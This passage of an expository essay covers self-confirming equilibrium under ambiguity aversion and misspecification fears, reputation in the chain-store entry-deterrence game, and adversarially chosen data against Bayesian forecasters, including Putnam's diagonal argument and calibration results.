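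To keep the player outside altogether, she must also be reluctant to try the low-stakes game. Battigalli and colleagues use the function $\varphi(U)=-e^{-\alpha U}$, where a higher $\alpha$ means more ambiguity aversion. They prove that an ambiguity-averse player values an untried matching game least when she gives equal weight to "all heads" and "all tails". If its two payoffs are $x$ and $y$, this lowest value is

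$$M(\alpha,x,y)=-\frac1\alpha\ln\Big(\tfrac12e^{-\alpha x}+\tfrac12e^{-\alpha y}\Big)$$

| Ambiguity aversion $\alpha$ | Lowest value of untried high-stakes game | Lowest value of untried low-stakes game | Where the player can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 2.00 | 1.50 | High stakes |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.49 | High stakes |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.38 | High or low stakes |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1.17 | High stakes, low stakes or outside |
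| Infinite (maxmin) | 0 | 1.00 | High stakes, low stakes or outside |

Play can settle on the low-stakes game once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.26, and on the outside option once $\alpha$ reaches about 3.28. If there are more matching games with higher stakes, the options on which play can settle appear one at a time as $\alpha$ rises, starting with the second-best game.

A maxmin player without experience compares the outside option's sure 1.2 with worst cases of 1 and 0, and takes the outside option. She learns nothing about her opponents from this, so she makes the same choice in the next round.

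Since the game is zero-sum, the opponents keep whatever she fails to win. They lose 1.5 per round instead of 2 if she settles in the low-stakes game, and 1.2 if she stays outside. They don't have to deceive her or even know her beliefs. Like the trader who refused bets, she never earns less on average than her safe option gives her, but she misses out on a better payoff.

### What the theorem says

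Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows with ambiguity aversion, provided that payoffs are observable, meaning that each player's feedback reveals her own payoff. One player is more ambiguity-averse than another if her function $\varphi$ is an increasing concave transformation of the other's function $\psi$. Take any equilibrium of the less averse players and keep the beliefs that support it. Then

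$$V_\varphi(s^*,\mu)=U(s^*,\sigma^*)=V_\psi(s^*,\mu)\ge V_\psi(s,\mu)\ge V_\varphi(s,\mu)$$

The equalities hold because a player who has used $s^*$ for a long time knows its expected payoff, $U(s^*,\sigma^*)$, so ambiguity aversion doesn't affect its value. The first inequality says that $s^*$ was already optimal for the less averse player. The second holds because greater aversion can only lower the value of an untested alternative. The different kinds of equilibrium are therefore nested:

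$$\text{Nash}\subseteq\text{Bayesian}\subseteq\text{smooth}\subseteq\text{maxmin}$$

The result concerns which steady states are possible. It doesn't imply that a more ambiguity-averse player earns less, or that she is likely to reach one of the added equilibria. The high-stakes outcome remains an equilibrium at every level of ambiguity aversion. Even a maxmin player with a long record in that game will stay, because its known average of 2 beats the alternatives, so her long-run outcome depends on which game she happened to settle in.

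The opponent doesn't always gain when a player is stuck, either. In another of their examples, two players each choose whether to stop for a payoff of 1 or continue. If both continue, they play a matching game in which the winner gets 4 and the loser 0. They would average 2 each by continuing, but if both are at least as ambiguity-averse as a square-root function implies, they can both stop forever and get 1 each.

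The theorem fails when the player can't observe her payoffs. For example, if she wants to reduce her opponent's consumption but never sees it, she learns nothing about the payoff of a matching game even after playing it for a long time. A maxmin player must then take the outside option, whereas a Bayesian never will, so the two sets of equilibria do not overlap.

Fuller feedback removes the extra equilibria. If the player learned after each round what her opponent would have done in both games, she would know the expected payoff of every option. Battigalli and colleagues show that all these kinds of equilibrium then coincide with Nash equilibrium. The opponents therefore have good reason to keep their plans for the high-stakes game private.

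The player could also escape by entering the high-stakes game and letting a fair coin choose her side, which gives her an average payoff of 2 whatever her opponents do. But if she tosses the coin before entering and it lands heads, she faces a bet on heads at unknown odds and would rather play for low stakes. So she has to commit to the coin's result beforehand, for example by letting a machine toss it and make the move. If payoffs are observable and every player can commit this way, ambiguity aversion no longer affects which equilibria are possible.

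### Games with several moves

The theorem assumes that a player chooses her whole strategy once and cannot change it. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. Its players choose one action at a time and foresee what they will want to do later. An ambiguity-averse player's later wishes can conflict with her earlier ones, as they did for the maxmin judge who reversed her plan after reading the report.

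They show by example that the set of equilibria then need not grow with ambiguity aversion. If a player can move again after leaving her usual path, greater aversion may change what she expects to do there, which can make leaving more attractive. The result still holds in games where no player moves more than once along any path and, in games without chance moves, for equilibria in which everyone in the same role plays the same way.

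In all these sequential games, every outcome that is possible with ambiguity-neutral players is also possible with ambiguity-averse ones, so this part of the theorem still holds. An analyst who assumes that everyone is a Bayesian will therefore overestimate how predictable long-run behaviour is.

### Players who doubt their models

Formenti asks what happens when players also fear misspecification, using preferences that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci derived from axioms. If $Q$ is the set of models a player can justify, she values an action at

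$$V(a)=J_{q\in Q}\Big(\min_{p}\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+c(p,q)\big\}\Big)$$

The penalty $c(p,q)$ is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. A lower penalty represents more fear of misspecification. The function $J$ represents her attitude to ambiguity by combining the results for the different models, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest.

Formenti shows that a more fearful player can abandon an equilibrium that a less fearful one would keep. In the counterexample, a player chooses between a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if her opponent plays left and 0 if he plays right. All opponents play left, and she sees every move, so only one belief fits her record. The penalty is $k$ times the squared difference between the share of opponents who play left under $p$ and under $q$. If $k=1$, the worst case is that half of them play left, which gives the bet a value of $0.5+0.25=0.75$,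 and she keeps betting. If she is more fearful, with $k=0.4$, the worst case is that none of them play left, which gives the bet a value of $0+0.4=0.4$. She then switches to the sure 0.5, although the bet has always paid 1.

This fear can also make a player abandon the good outcome in the matching game. Suppose she knows from long experience that the odds in the high-stakes game are even, and applies the same kind of penalty to the share of heads, with $k=4$. Her worst case is that she never wins, which carries a penalty of $4\times0.5^2=1$. She values the game at 1, so she would rather take the sure 1.2. The low-stakes game at even odds is worth 1.44 to her, so she can stay there. Ambiguity aversion alone could not make her leave the high-stakes game, because she knows its odds.

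Formenti recovers the monotone result by adding two assumptions. Payoffs must be observable, as they already are in the counterexample. When the player evaluates an action, she must also rule out any distribution that would give different feedback for that action than the model she started with. The remaining distributions all give the action the same expected payoff, so the minimum is the ordinary expected payoff. Formenti acknowledges that such players behave as if they no longer feared misspecification. The result is in effect a slightly more general version of the 2015 theorem.

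### Whether experimentation would release the player

A patient player might accept a bad round or two to learn from them. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies an ambiguity-averse agent who considers future payoffs and experiments whenever it seems worthwhile. The paper proves that the agent's actions and beliefs still converge to a self-confirming equilibrium, which may not be a Nash equilibrium.

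They also argue that ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experimentation. An agent that learns only from its payoffs can learn only from options whose payoff distributions it doesn't know, and an ambiguity-averse agent avoids those. This makes it more likely to get stuck, even in problems where the set of possible equilibria is the same for all attitudes to ambiguity. The argument is an important addition to the 2015 theorem, which doesn't cover how likely a bad equilibrium is.

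In the matching game, patience can lead even a maxmin player to try the high-stakes game, if she evaluates a long plan as a whole. Suppose she values each round 10% less than the one before, and the share of opponents who choose heads in the high-stakes game is unknown but fixed. Whatever that share is, she can expect an average of between 1.89 and 2.11 per round there by alternating between heads and tails. Even the worst case beats the low-stakes game's 1.5, and she will eventually learn from her record that the odds are even. But a single round has a worst case of 0, so she won't start if she expects to lose her nerve and return to the low-stakes game after one round.

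A player who experimented by posterior sampling would enter the high-stakes game at once. This method draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Under every hypothesis, one side of the high-stakes game is worth at least 2, so the player would enter whichever hypothesis was drawn. The method is less dependable when none of the hypotheses is true. According to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), the sampler may then settle on a wrong model or keep switching between models forever, even with unlimited data.

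### A concern that fades with good fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes an agent whose fear of misspecification depends on how well its models have explained the past. It updates its beliefs $\mu$ over models by Bayes' rule and values an action at

$$\sum_q\mu(q)\,\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+\frac1\lambda D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The concern $\lambda$ falls when the models fit well and rises when they fit badly. If the true process is among the models, the agent's behaviour converges to a self-confirming equilibrium of the ordinary Bayesian kind.

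This would lead the player to leave the low-stakes game. Suppose she correctly believes that both games have even odds, and starts with $\lambda=1$. For such games, Lanzani's formula gives the same values as $M$ above with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$, so the high-stakes game is worth 0.68 to her and the low-stakes game 1.38. She plays for low stakes, and her model fits the results. Once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.28, she values the high-stakes game more and switches to it. She stays because her model fits the results there too.

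But she learns nothing from the low-stakes game about how opponents behave in the other one. She moves because her models fit well in one game, which makes her trust them in both. She averages over her models, so she is neutral towards ambiguity. A player who disliked not knowing which model was right could stay in the low-stakes game even after she stopped fearing misspecification. Lanzani leaves the combination of ambiguity aversion and fear of misspecification to future work.

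If none of the agent's models is true, its long-run behaviour depends on how harshly it judges their failures. A lenient agent reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, like the seller who charged 5. A demanding agent ends up using the maxmin rule over all distributions that give positive probability only to outcomes that actually occur. In the matching game, such a player would take the outside option even after playing the high-stakes game for a long time, because she would no longer trust the odds she had observed.

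Between these extremes, Lanzani describes an agent that judges its models by a standard likelihood-ratio test. In the long run, this agent always secures at least its best guaranteed payoff, and it has no regret if its models include the truth. But it may never settle on one action. If its models fit the results of a cautious action well, it becomes less concerned that they are wrong and tries a bolder one. It then retreats if the models fit the new results badly. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain why central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive monetary policy.

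## Entrants who learn from an incumbent's record

The player in the matching games never met the same people twice, so neither side could gain from building a record. A firm that faces one potential competitor after another can. In the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten described in 1978, an incumbent has a monopoly in many markets. A different entrant considers each market in turn, after seeing what happened in the earlier ones. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can share the market or fight, for example by slashing prices. The payoffs might look like this:

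| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten showed that if the number of markets is finite and everyone knows the payoffs, the incumbent never fights an entrant, even though fighting the first few might seem a good way to scare off the rest. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the incumbent shares, and the last entrant comes in whatever has happened before. A fight in the second-last market therefore can't change anything, so the incumbent shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. By this argument, entrant 101 should come in even if the first 100 all came in and met a fight, a case Wolitzky (2024) raises in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*.

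### A small chance that the incumbent likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making entrants slightly unsure of the incumbent's payoffs. Suppose 1% of incumbents are tough, meaning they enjoy fighting and always fight, while the rest have the payoffs in the table. Entrants know the 1% figure and update from it by Bayes' rule.

If a normal incumbent shares a market, it reveals its type and every later entrant comes in. In equilibrium, an entrant with $n$ markets left, counting its own, stays out if it believes the incumbent is tough with probability above $0.5^n$. With 100 markets and a prior probability of 0.01 that the incumbent is tough, the first 94 entrants stay out, because the 94th has 7 markets left and $0.5^7$ is less than 0.01. A normal incumbent earns 188 in those 94 markets without fighting, whereas it would earn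 nothing there if entrants knew its type.

The threat weakens near the end. With six markets left, the entrant comes in, and a normal incumbent fights 31% of the time. Counting tough incumbents, the chance of a fight is 32%, so a fight raises the probability that the incumbent is tough to $0.01/0.32=3.1\%$. The next entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out.

The entrants are harmed even though their prior is correct. If normal incumbents never fought, an entrant would earn $0.99\times0.5-0.01\times0.5=0.49$ on average by coming in. The 94 entrants that stay out get 0, so each loses 0.49. The judge with a correct prior wasn't harmed because the prosecutor could change only what she saw, but the incumbent can change what entry is worth. The entrants would even be better off if they couldn't see the record, since a normal incumbent would then have no reason to fight. Good's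 result about free evidence doesn't cover cases where someone else acts differently because the agent can see the evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion without assuming that some incumbents enjoy fighting. In their model, entrants think the incumbent might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As the probability they assign to this shrinks towards zero, the probability that the threat of a fight deters entry stays above a fixed level, while the probability of a fight goes to zero. A lack of price wars is therefore poor evidence that incumbents aren't using the threat. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against newcomers, and suggest that price wars with Maxwell House may have kept Procter & Gamble from bringing its Folger's coffee to New York City.

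### How many fights the incumbent needs

These results depend on which unusual types the entrants consider. As Wolitzky notes, a small chance that the incumbent always shares would change nothing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a more general result by putting a lower bound on the incumbent's payoff instead of working out the whole equilibrium. Their result allows the prior to include any number of other types, as long as it gives some weight to a type that always fights.

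Let $\mu$ be the probability an entrant gives to the always-fighting type, and $f$ the total probability it gives to a fight, whatever the incumbent's type. After a fight, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{f}$$

because the fighting type fights for certain. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, a fight never lowers $\mu$. If the entrant had thought a fight less likely than $g$, the fight multiplies $\mu$ by more than $1/g$. After $k$ such fights, $\mu$ is more than $\mu_0/g^k$, where $\mu_0$ is the prior. A probability can't exceed 1, so

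$$k<\frac{\ln\mu_0}{\ln g}$$

With the payoffs in the table, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so $g=0.5$. For a prior of 0.01, the limit is 6.6, so there are at most six fights. Six fights would raise $\mu$ successively to at least 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. The seventh entrant would then think a fight more likely than not and stay out. Entrants that stay out learn nothing about how the incumbent would have responded, but this doesn't matter to the incumbent, which wants them to stay out.

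At worst, an incumbent that always fights has to fight the first six entrants and then has its markets to itself. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its average payoff is at least

$$-(1-\gamma^6)+2\gamma^6=3\gamma^6-1$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ this is 1.82, close to the maximum of 2. The incumbent must earn at least this much in any Nash equilibrium, since it could always choose to fight every entrant. The number of fights needed grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks, so 19 would be enough even if entrants gave the fighting type a one-in-a-million chance.

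As with the prosecutor's investigation, the formula doesn't include the true frequency, here the share of incumbents who are committed to fighting. If no incumbent were really committed, the entrants' prior would be wrong and the strategy would work just as well. Wolitzky points out that the record only has to make entrants expect the incumbent to fight, not convince them that it is the fighting type. But the incumbent must give up profit to build its record, unlike an opponent who picks the data a forecaster sees.

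### What makes deterrence fail

An incumbent won't fight entrants if it is too impatient. The guarantee above is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.83, although an incumbent may do better than its guarantee. Fighting can't be worthwhile if $\gamma$ is below one third. It lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 today and can at best secure 2 in every later market, which is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. That gain is less than 1 when $\gamma$ is below one third, and Kreps and Wilson show that a normal incumbent then shares at the first entry.

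Subsidizing entrants can make deterrence unprofitable for the incumbent. If a subsidy of 0.25 raises an entrant's payoff to 0.75 when the incumbent shares the market and −0.25 when it fights, the entrant comes in unless the chance of a fight is above 75%, and the maximum number of fights rises from 6 to 16. A smaller subsidy could backfire, since *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) finds that a small entry subsidy makes the incumbent fight more aggressively, while a large one encourages it to share.

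*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) lets entrants also learn from a noisy public signal of the incumbent's type in every period. If the incumbent is normal, these signals lower the log odds that it is tough by an average of $D$ per period, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the signals of a normal and a tough incumbent. Fighting still raises a normal incumbent's reputation, but the signals then gradually erode it.

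With the payoffs in the table, Dilmé and Kolb's conditions imply that a sufficiently patient incumbent can still deter entry in a long enough game if $D$ is at most $\tfrac23\ln2\approx0.46$. For normally distributed signals with equal variance, this means the two types' average signals are at most 0.96 standard deviations apart. If they are more than about 2.24 standard deviations apart, an incumbent with a low enough initial reputation can't deter even the first entrant, however patient it is and however many markets remain. In that case, the share of periods in which a normal incumbent faces entry approaches 100% as the game gets longer.

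Noisy observation of the incumbent's actions is less of a problem in itself. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the payoff result to this case, provided that outcomes are enough to tell the incumbent's strategies apart statistically. But Wolitzky describes a theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a player with a strong reputation starts to deviate occasionally because observers will blame bad luck. These lapses eventually destroy the reputation, although a patient player has already collected most of its value by then.

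Noise does more damage when the observers' model is slightly wrong. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) gives an example in which a firm wants to sell its premium product to customers who want it only if the firm provides high quality. High quality earns a good review 90% of the time and low quality 50%. Without a reputation, the firm's average payoff is at most 1.75. If customers think it might be committed to high quality, a very patient firm can get almost 2. But if they wrongly think that a committed firm would get good reviews 91% of the time, a 90% record fits a normal firm that happens to provide high quality slightly better than it fits a committed one. The divergence is only 0.0006 per review, so the odds of commitment take about 1,170 reviews to halve, but a patient enough firm cares mostly about what happens after that. Vong proves that its payoff falls back to at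 most 1.75, however small the customers' error. Vong suggests that entrants could similarly attribute what they see to demand conditions instead of an incumbent's toughness.

Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, find that a reputation can also fail when observers aren't sure how actions translate into signals. According to Vong, reputation building is difficult in their model because the same signal can indicate good behaviour in one state of the world and bad behaviour in another.

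Finally, the entrant may also have a long-term interest. Kreps and Wilson show that the outcome of their basic model stays the same if a single entrant gets every chance to enter. The outcome changes if that entrant might be a type that profits from entry even when the incumbent fights. Both firms then have a reputation to protect, and the result is a price war. In each round, a normal firm gives in with a small probability, even though both firms may be almost certain to lose money in the short run by holding out.

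### Entrants with a range of priors

Suppose that entrants consider every prior from 0.001 to 0.05 for the always-fighting type and follow the maxmin rule. Staying out gives a payoff of 0 under every prior, while entry looks worst under the highest. An entrant therefore comes in only if the chance of a fight, calculated from the prior of 0.05, is at most one half. Each fight after an entry then at least doubles the highest probability of the always-fighting type, from 0.05 to at least 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The number of fights is therefore at most $\ln0.05/\ln0.5\approx4.3$, so there can be no more than four.

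| Entrants | Most fights needed | Incumbent's guaranteed average, $\gamma=0.9$ | Same, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 0.001 | 9 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 6 | 0.59 | 1.82 |
| Bayesian, prior 0.0255 (midpoint) | 5 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Maxmin, priors 0.001 to 0.05 | 4 | 0.97 | 1.88 |
| Maxmin, priors 0.001 to 0.2 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.94 |

Ambiguity aversion thus makes deterrence easier, and it matters most when the incumbent is fairly impatient. An incumbent with $\gamma=0.8$ is guaranteed a positive payoff against these maxmin entrants but not against Bayesians with a prior of 0.01. With 100 markets, the first 96 entrants stay out instead of the first 94. If 1% of incumbents are tough, the two additional entrants who stay out each lose 0.49 compared with a world in which normal incumbents never fight.

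These entrants have a safe option and a range that includes the truth, the same conditions that protected the trader from bad bets. But the trader's safe option was also her default, while an entrant would normally come in, so caution makes it stay out, as the incumbent wants. The calculation also assumes that entrants know how a normal incumbent behaves. If they were unsure about that too, their worst case would include more fights and they would stay out even sooner.

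A related model in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019) supports a similar conclusion, although it has only one entrant and the incumbent never fights. Instead, the incumbent sets a low price to make the entrant think the incumbent's costs are low. Suppose the market price is 10 minus total output, and the incumbent's unit cost is 0, 2 or 4.8. The entrant has a unit cost of 3 and pays a fee of 3 to enter.

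If the incumbent's cost is 2, its most profitable output is 4 units, which earns 16. It earns 15 if it instead produces 5 units, as it would if its cost were 0. If this deters entry, it earns 16 in the next period rather than 9. An incumbent with a cost of 4.8 would lose too much by copying this output, so an entrant that sees 5 units knows only that the cost is 0 or 2. The entrant would lose 1.22 by entering if the cost is 0 and gain 1 if it is 2. If the entrant's probability that the cost is 0 ranges from 20% to 60%, a Bayesian that uses the midpoint expects to gain 0.11 and enters, while a maxmin entrant uses the worst case, 60%, expects to lose 0.33 and stays out.

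Hanany and colleagues use the smooth model with an updating rule that keeps the entrant to its original plan. They prove that, under some further conditions on costs and the ordering of the priors, enough ambiguity aversion deters the entrant if at least one of its candidate priors makes entry unprofitable after the low price. Their entrant is unsure about costs, not about whether the incumbent will repeat its past behaviour, so the model supports the direction of the chain-store calculation but not the drop from six fights to four.

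The effect reverses when the long-lived player wants to be trusted rather than feared. In Vong's quality game, a customer should buy the premium product if the chance of high quality is at least one half. Suppose customers see past quality perfectly, and each considers a range of priors, from 0.001 to 0.05, that the firm is committed to high quality. Both products are worth less to them when quality is low, so a maxmin customer uses the lowest prior. The firm may then have to provide high quality nine times before customers buy the premium product, compared with six times for Bayesian customers with a prior of 0.01.

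Rojas and Vergara (2021), in *Ambiguity and long-run cooperation in strategic games*, also find that ambiguity can make good behaviour harder to sustain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas and two-firm competition they study, each side cooperates because it fears retaliation, and more ambiguity makes cooperation less likely because it makes the punishments less effective. In the chain-store calculation, by contrast, ambiguity makes the threat of punishment more effective, because the entrants know how much they would lose in a fight and are unsure only how likely one is.

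## A forecaster whose opponent picks the data

The incumbent had to give up profit to build the record that entrants saw. Other counterparties can choose the data for free. Suppose a forecaster watches a series of outcomes, each 0 or 1, and before each one announces the probability that it will be 1. She believes the outcomes come from a coin with an unknown bias, and her prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $r$ ones in $n$ rounds, Bayes' rule gives a forecast known as Laplace's rule:

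$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

Her opponent knows this, so in each round he works out her forecast and makes the outcome 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. In the table, the logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

| Round | Ones so far | Forecast | Outcome | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
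| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.85 |

The outcomes alternate throughout the game. If she predicts a 1 whenever her forecast is at least one half, and a 0 otherwise, she is wrong every time. If she also bets one unit on each prediction at even odds, she loses 100 units in 100 rounds, although her forecasts imply a total gain of about 1.9 units. If she skipped the rounds where her forecast is exactly one half, she would still lose 50 units.

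Yet her probabilities are nearly as good as any fixed forecast could be:

| Total over 100 rounds | Forecaster | Best fixed choice | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong yes-or-no predictions | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Squared error | 26.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic loss | 71.4 | 69.3 | 2.1 |

After 10,000 rounds, the excess in wrong predictions would be 5,000 and the excess in logarithmic loss only 4.4.

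### Why the logarithmic loss stays small

A Bayesian's probability for a whole sequence $x$ is an average over her hypotheses, weighted by her prior $w$. An average of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $\theta$

$$P(x)=\sum_{\theta'}w(\theta')P_{\theta'}(x)\ \ge\ w(\theta)P_\theta(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln P(x)\ \le\ -\ln P_\theta(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w(\theta)}$$

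The left side is her total logarithmic loss. It exceeds the loss of any hypothesis she considered by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight, no matter how long the sequence is or who chose it. For the same reason, the trader who gave the truth a 10% chance kept at least a tenth of her relative wealth.

Laplace's prior spreads its weight so evenly that no single bias has any, so the bound needs a small change. The probability it gives to a particular sequence with $r$ ones is

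$$\int_0^1\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{r}}$$

The best fixed forecast is the actual share of ones, $\hat p=r/n$. The forecaster's excess loss over it is

$$\ln(n+1)+\ln\left[\binom{n}{r}\hat p^{\,r}(1-\hat p)^{n-r}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a coin with bias $\hat p$ lands on 1 exactly $r$ times, so it can't exceed 1, and the excess is at most $\ln(n+1)$. For 100 rounds this limit is 4.6, which she would reach if every outcome were the same. With 50 ones, the probability is 0.080, its lowest possible value, and the excess is 2.1. The sequence that makes all her yes-or-no predictions wrong has 50 ones, so it is among those on which her logarithmic loss is closest to that of the best fixed forecast.

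The form of the loss makes this difference because the opponent profits from jumps in the prediction. When her forecast is close to one half, her logarithmic loss is about 0.69 whichever outcome he picks, so he gains little by choosing. A yes-or-no prediction switches from "no" to "yes" when her forecast moves from 0.499 to 0.5, and he can make either one wrong. Someone who divides her wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to her forecasts, as the traders with logarithmic utility did, would still have 12% of it after 100 rounds at even odds, whereas someone who bets a unit on every prediction would eventually lose any fixed budget.

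The bound compares her only with hypotheses she considered. A fixed forecast of one half predicts strictly alternating outcomes poorly, so she could give 1% of her prior to "0, 1, 0, 1, and so on". Her total loss on that sequence would then be at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6. But her first forecast would put the probability of a 1 at 0.495, so the opponent would start with a 1 and rule the pattern out immediately. He can choose the opposite of each yes-or-no prediction against any forecaster whose forecasts he can compute. All her predictions will then be wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

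### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to use logic to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to calculate its forecasts by a mechanical rule. It would also have to eventually give the correct next outcome a probability above one half when shown any pattern that a mechanical rule can generate.

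No machine can both make computable forecasts and learn every computable pattern. If its forecasts are computable, so is the sequence an opponent produces by always picking an outcome to which the machine gives a probability of at most one half. Putnam's argument doesn't require a real opponent, because this sequence is a computable pattern that the machine can't learn. The universal prior behind the simulators' case, a later proposal, gives up some computability to avoid the problem, but Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that a generalised version of the argument defeats it too.

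### A forecaster who can't doubt her own calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that every coherent Bayesian who gets daily feedback is certain she will be calibrated in the long run. Someone may test her on any infinite set of days, provided that the decision to include a day uses only what she knew when she made the forecast. Write $\pi_k$ for her average forecast over the test days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ for the share of those days on which the event happened. By her own prior, with probability 1,

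$$p_k-\pi_k\to0$$

The proof relies on the fact that, whatever has happened so far, she expects the next error (the outcome minus its forecast) to be zero on average. It divides the error on the $m$-th test day by $m$ and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds $\tfrac14\sum 1/m^2=\pi^2/24\approx0.41$ (here $\pi$ is the usual constant), so the sum converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

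The opponent's sequence fails this test if the test days are those with high forecasts or those with low ones:

| Rounds | Number | Average forecast | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at least one half | 50 | 0.500 | 0% |
| Forecast below one half | 50 | 0.481 | 100% |
| All | 100 | 0.490 | 50% |

Some simpler tests would miss the problem. Dawid gives the example of Laplace's rule, whose forecasts converge whenever the share of ones does. Grouping rounds by approximate forecast therefore eventually puts them all in one group, where the average forecast matches the share of ones. Checking only the rounds that follow a 1 would reveal the pattern, because here a 1 is always followed by a 0.

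Before the game, the forecaster put the chance of getting all 100 predictions wrong at about 1 in $10^{31}$. Even when this happens, she can't coherently conclude that her forecasts are unreliable, because her prior already fixed how she would respond to every possible record. Dawid shows that adjusting sequential forecasts to correct past miscalibration is incoherent. He thought a forecaster should do it anyway, and treat her own probabilities as tentatively as those of a computer system she could replace if it failed. He admitted that the replacement isn't guaranteed to do better.

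The opponent can still defeat the forecaster after she switches models. Suppose she keeps an alternative model in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous outcome, with a uniform prior on each of the two chances, and switches to it when the Bayes factor in its favor reaches at least 20. She switches after nine rounds, when the factor reaches 25. A 1 has followed a 0 all four times, so she now forecasts a 1 with probability 5/6, and the opponent makes the next outcome 0.

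In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not Dawid's worry about it. He argued that coherence requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, so someone who is sure that it will rain on exactly the odd-numbered days is coherent. He also objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and that nobody could specify in advance how they would respond to all future evidence.

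Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some prior could be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in one page. Let nature look at each forecast $x$ and make it rain with probability

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & x\le\tfrac12\\ 1-x & x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Suppose the opponent makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that the two are never equal. For example, it rains 90% of the time when the forecaster says 40%, and 20% of the time when she says 80%. Any forecast she repeats indefinitely will then be wrong. The chance of rain has to jump at some forecast, because if it varied continuously, it would equal the forecast at some value between 0 and 1, and she could forecast that value. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that she can stay approximately calibrated against any opponent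 if she draws her forecast at random and the opponent must choose the outcome before seeing the draw.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Dawid could still answer that a Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which she fails, so in her view they are negligible. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, replied that by another standard they are nearly all the sequences there are. His standard can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of outcomes by a block of any finite length. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on both her high and her low forecasts, and the second doesn't. The second player uses the opponent's rule, which produces an error of at least one half in every round. Even if the first player has arranged 1,000 perfectly calibrated rounds, at most another 1,000 will push the average error in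 one of the two groups to 0.25. The second player can do this on every turn, so the two averages never both settle at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the final sequence out of it, so the set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated is meagre.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot turned this into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. An agent sees a sequence one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic. No finite amount of data settles this, so an open-minded agent can always be persuaded either way. Whoever supplies the digits can therefore follow a periodic sequence until the agent thinks periodicity more likely than not, depart from it until she thinks the opposite, and repeat this forever. With one open-minded prior that Belot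 constructs, suitable digits can each cut her odds on the property by a factor of at least 4.5, and others can eventually double them each time.

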